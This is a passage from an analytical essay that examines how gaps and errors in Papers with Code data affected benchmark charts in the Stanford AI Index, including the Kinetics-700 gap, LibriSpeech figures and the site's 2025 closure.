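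This history supports the Index's main message. Scores on new tests rose quickly soon after the flat lines of 2022 and 2023, so AI had not stopped improving. Gaps in Papers with Code can't fully explain the slowdown, because it also appeared on Cityscapes and SuperGLUE, whose scores came from official leaderboards. The compilers had good reason to replace old benchmarks, even where they used "saturation" too loosely to explain why a particular line was flat.

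The Index's annual schedule has become a bigger problem as benchmarks reach their limits faster. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported a top score of 31.3% by the end of 2025 and described the benchmark as "designed to stay difficult". QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and that Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, had declared the tier saturated. This happened about fourteen months after Tier 4 launched, and only one edition of the Index came out in that time.

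## What went wrong, or could, with one aggregator behind many charts

Papers with Code may have held only about a third of the papers that set records on its benchmarks. This estimate comes from *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which used the site's data.

### How much the site missed

The researchers randomly picked 20 datasets from Papers with Code, ten for language and ten for computer vision. On Google Scholar, they found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited those datasets. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers, and 14 of them (3.84%) reported a new state of the art. That rate suggests about 291 record-setting papers in the whole collection. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, about 32.6% of that estimate.

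The 3.84% figure rests on fourteen papers, too few to justify two decimal places. The researchers chose their sample size to give a margin of error of 5%, which is larger than the figure itself. By a standard calculation, the sample is compatible with anything from about 175 to 480 record-setting papers, so coverage could have been anywhere from 20% to 54%.

It is also unclear what the 14 papers are. The researchers say they checked whether each paper had a result that was a record at the time and that the site did not cover. If all 14 were missing from the site, the total should also include the 95 papers that the site did have, which lowers coverage to about 25%. On the other hand, the 291 could be too high, because the researchers judged records against the site's own tables, and a gap in a table can make a later, lower score look like a record.

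Ott and colleagues still thought the coverage was good enough for "meaningful aggregated analyses". They wanted to describe patterns across 3,765 benchmarks, such as how many improve steadily and how many stall, and a few missing records make little difference to such counts. They also cited Koch and colleagues, who had found that the papers missing from the site mostly had few citations. Ott and colleagues warned that their results were mainly about how researchers use benchmarks, and less about how capable AI had become. The AI Index used the same data to show how capable AI had become, one benchmark at a time, so gaps could affect its results much more.

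The researchers also found errors in the data. The site marked 87 of 749 metrics as better when higher on some benchmarks and better when lower on others, and the researchers had to sort these out by hand. A best-so-far line drawn in the wrong direction would show the worst results, though anyone making the chart would probably notice.

### What one missing record does to a line

Suppose four papers report scores on an invented benchmark: 70 in 2018, 80 in 2019, 76 in 2020 and 82 in 2021. The table shows the best-so-far line with all four papers, and then with one missing.

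| End of year | All four papers | Without the 80 | Without the 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2019 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 2020 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| 2021 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Leaving out the score of 76 doesn't change the line, because it was never a record. Leaving out the 80 flattens the line in 2019 and makes the 76 a record, so the gain in 2021 looks like six points instead of two. If the 82 were missing, the line would stay flat at 80 from 2019 onwards, and a reader might conclude that the benchmark was saturated.

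An aggregator can therefore miss most of the papers on a benchmark and still produce an accurate chart, as long as it includes the record-setting ones. Ott and colleagues' estimate counts only record-setting papers, so it is more worrying than a low share of all papers would be.

### The Kinetics gap

Something very similar happened with a chart in the 2022 edition. Kinetics-400, Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700 are sets of ten-second YouTube clips, and a system has to name the action in each clip from a list of 400, 600 or 700 actions. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between the best scores on Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700 had shrunk from 27.14 percentage points in 2020 to 7.4 "in one short year". It called this the most striking aspect of progress on the three datasets.

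The 7.4 figure is a small error. The chart's final scores are 89.1% for Kinetics-400, 89.6% for Kinetics-600 and 82.2% for Kinetics-700, so 7.4 is the gap between Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700. The correct figure is 6.9 percentage points, the gap between Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700.

The 27.14 figure has a bigger problem. The appendix lists only three papers for the Kinetics-700 line, and two of them came out in December 2021 and January 2022, so the 2020 point must come from the third, *Learn to cycle* (Stergiou and Poppe, 2020). Its two best models scored 56.46% and 56.83%. Adding 27.14 to the lower score gives exactly 83.6% for Kinetics-400, so the compilers probably used that one.

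Neither score was a record. The same results table gives 57.33% for SlowFast, an older model, and Stergiou and Poppe described their method as "on par" with the best models on Kinetics-700. The dataset's makers had also done better a year earlier with I3D, a standard model they meant as a baseline. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) reports that it scored 58.7% on the validation clips and 57.3% on the test clips.

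These scores are comparable enough for this purpose. Carreira and colleagues kept the test labels private and asked researchers to report validation scores. Stergiou and Poppe say they followed the suggested split, so they almost certainly used the validation clips. Even if they used the test clips, the baseline was higher. An updated version of the dataset, described in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020), came out four months after their paper, so it doesn't explain the difference. About 3% of the YouTube clips disappear each year, so two teams rarely have identical copies, but this should have only a small effect.

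A far higher score was already public. A team from JD AI Research, part of a Chinese online retailer, won the 2019 Kinetics challenge and described its system in *Trimmed Action Recognition, Dense-Captioning Events in Videos, and Spatio-temporal Action Localization* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the dataset just "Kinetics", but Carreira and colleagues confirm that the challenge used Kinetics-700 and that this team came first of 15.

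The table shows how the 2020 gap changes with the score used for Kinetics-700, taking 83.6% as the score for Kinetics-400.

| Kinetics-700 result | Validation score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stergiou and Poppe, the Index's probable choice | 56.46% | 27.1 |
| Dataset makers' baseline | 58.7% | 24.9 |
| JD AI Research, best single component | 70.63% | 13.0 |
| JD AI Research, images and motion combined | 72.82% | 10.8 |
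| JD AI Research, full ensemble | 76.37% | 7.2 |

The ensemble's score is slightly inflated because the team used the validation clips to set each component's weight. But even the best single component cuts the 2020 gap by more than half. With the full ensemble, the gap had hardly changed by the 2022 edition.

Comparing the same model's scores on both datasets gives a better measure of how the gap changed. The I3D baseline scored 68.4% on the Kinetics-400 test set and 57.3% on the Kinetics-700 test set, a gap of 11.1 points. MTV, the model at the top of the 2022 chart, had a gap of 6.9 points. The gap probably narrowed by about four points over two and a half years, rather than 20 points in one year.

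It isn't clear whether the compilers' arXiv search and Papers with Code both missed the JD AI Research paper, or the compilers saw it and left it out. The paper would have been easy to miss because it covers three separate tasks and never uses the name "Kinetics-700", so a search for that name would not have found it.

### Other lines with few papers

The STL-10 line in the same edition relies on four papers, one for each year from 2018 to 2021. The best score improved from 25.4 to 7.71 between the 2021 and 2022 editions. Such a large gain may be real, but with one paper a year, the chart can't show whether it came all at once or whether another team had already achieved part of it.

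The appendix makes the 7.71 figure harder to check. It attaches the last word of the third paper's title to the start of the fourth's, and the fourth paper seems to have no link of its own. The fourth paper must be the source of the 2021 record, because the other three came out earlier.

Several lines for systems with extra training data are based on even fewer papers. Those for object detection on COCO, English-to-French translation and English-to-German translation have two papers each. The Index found that systems with extra training data led on nine out of ten benchmarks, and these three were probably among the ten.

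### The LibriSpeech discrepancy

The 2022 chart gives the lowest error rate on test-other, the harder LibriSpeech test set, as 2.50%. The text gives it as 2.0%, from a model called w2v-BERT. The appendix lists the w2v-BERT paper as a source for the chart, so both numbers should describe the same result.

The chart is probably right. The previous edition's best score was 2.6%, and Stanford HAI described progress on LibriSpeech as plateauing. A fall to 2.5% fits that description, but a fall to 2.0% would have removed nearly a quarter of the errors in one year.

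Nothing suggests that Papers with Code caused this discrepancy. An error on the leaderboard would most likely have affected the chart, but the doubtful number is in the text. The simplest explanation is a typing mistake, and the edition has other slips of this kind. For example, it says that each Kinetics dataset has 650,000 clips, but only Kinetics-700 is that large, and Kinetics-400 has about 306,000.

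A different LibriSpeech problem could have started on the site. For both test sets, the appendix lists a paper called *SpeechStew: Simply Mix All Available Speech Recognition Data to Train One Large Neural Network* among the systems without extra training data, but its title suggests that it belongs with those that used extra data. SpeechStew is the only 2021 paper on either list, so it may be the source of the final scores of 1.7% and 3.3%.

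A contributor to Papers with Code may have forgotten to mark the SpeechStew result as using extra data, or the compilers may have put it in the wrong group. If this was a mistake, it doesn't weaken the nine-out-of-ten finding, because systems with extra data already led on both test sets and moving SpeechStew into their group could not reduce that lead.

### How well the safeguards worked

The 2022 edition had three safeguards against mistakes in the aggregator's data. The first was the compilers' own search of arXiv, but the Kinetics-700 line still fell at least 14 points short of a record.

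The second was the published list of papers for each chart. This was much more useful to outsiders because it lets them trace a point, such as the 2020 one for Kinetics-700, to a paper. But the lists don't show which number the compilers took from each paper, which matters when a paper reports results for several models, as Stergiou and Poppe's does.

The third safeguard was public data folders. The 2022 edition links to a Google Drive folder with the raw data and images of every chart, and Stanford HAI had also provided a data folder for the 2021 technical chapter. Readers can use the folders to check the exact value of a point instead of estimating it from a line. The folders are less help with missing results, because a spreadsheet of the scores on a chart doesn't include scores that nobody found.

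To find a missing record, someone has to know the benchmark well or look somewhere that the compilers didn't.

### What official leaderboards would have fixed

An official leaderboard would have prevented the Kinetics-700 problem, and the compilers came close to using one. For the next chart in the 2022 edition, about finding activities in longer videos, they used the evaluation page of the 2019 ActivityNet challenge. Carreira and colleagues direct readers to the same page to submit Kinetics-700 results, so the winning system's score was part of a competition the compilers were already using.

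The challenge would have been an awkward replacement for the papers, though. It ranked systems by an average of their top-1 and top-5 errors, while the Index's chart shows top-1 accuracy. It also covered only the teams that entered.

Official leaderboards generally avoid copying errors and test every system on the same examples. When the organisers keep the answers private, it is also harder to tune a system to the test. Official leaderboards don't necessarily solve the labelling problem, because the organisers often have to trust developers to say what data they used. Mistakes in a benchmark's answers affect an official leaderboard as much as any other. A leaderboard also can't prevent slips in the Index's own text, such as the 7.4 or the 2.0%.

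When an official leaderboard closes, the loss usually affects one benchmark, whereas the loss of an aggregator affects hundreds or thousands at once.

### What disappeared in July 2025

Meta closed Papers with Code on July 24 or 25, 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The leaderboards and the public interface that let other programs retrieve their data went offline. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the old address now redirects to a page of trending papers run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CodeSOTA has an interest in describing the loss as serious because it promotes its own leaderboards as a replacement, but people at Hugging Face and users of the old site have also described the closure and the redirect.

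The closure of Papers with Code removed an important part of the Index's evidence. The 2022 appendix alone links to 23 of the site's leaderboards. For most of those benchmarks, readers can still follow links to the papers, but the appendix lists no papers for the SQuAD 1.1 scores.

The sources are harder to trace in the 2021 edition. A reader can still find the ImageNet papers by title, but the STL-10, Cityscapes and LibriSpeech charts have no paper titles to search for.

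Copies of the data survive in at least two places. A frozen archive called paperswithcode-data holds the old records in a machine-readable format. Ott and colleagues also built a dataset from an official export dated July 30, 2022, and deposited it in Zenodo, a public research archive. They reorganised the records, so their dataset isn't an exact copy of the site, but it is especially useful because the export dates from about four months after the 2022 AI Index came out.

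Someone could use these copies to settle some open questions about that edition. If the JD AI Research result is in the July 2022 data, the compilers may have overlooked it, although a user could have added it after March. If it is absent, it was missing from the site too. The copies would also show whether the site had marked SpeechStew as using extra training data.

### The 2026 revival

A member of Hugging Face's open-source team has since started a new version of the site. The developer, nielz_r, says in a Hacker News post, *Reviving Papers with Code*, that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards. For now, nielz_r checks the results personally. The first papers include the language models Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and the object-detection system RF-DETR. The site also covers top models from some existing leaderboards, including one for speech recognition.

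So far, the developer has added only well-known papers already recognised as record holders. This is a reasonable way to start a best-so-far line, but it depends on one person knowing where the records are. A challenge report like the one from JD AI Research would be easy to overlook again.

The revival does not repair the Index's old links. *Reviving Papers with Code* gives the site's new address, which ends in .co, but the links in the Index's appendices still go to the .com address, which now leads to Hugging Face's trending page.
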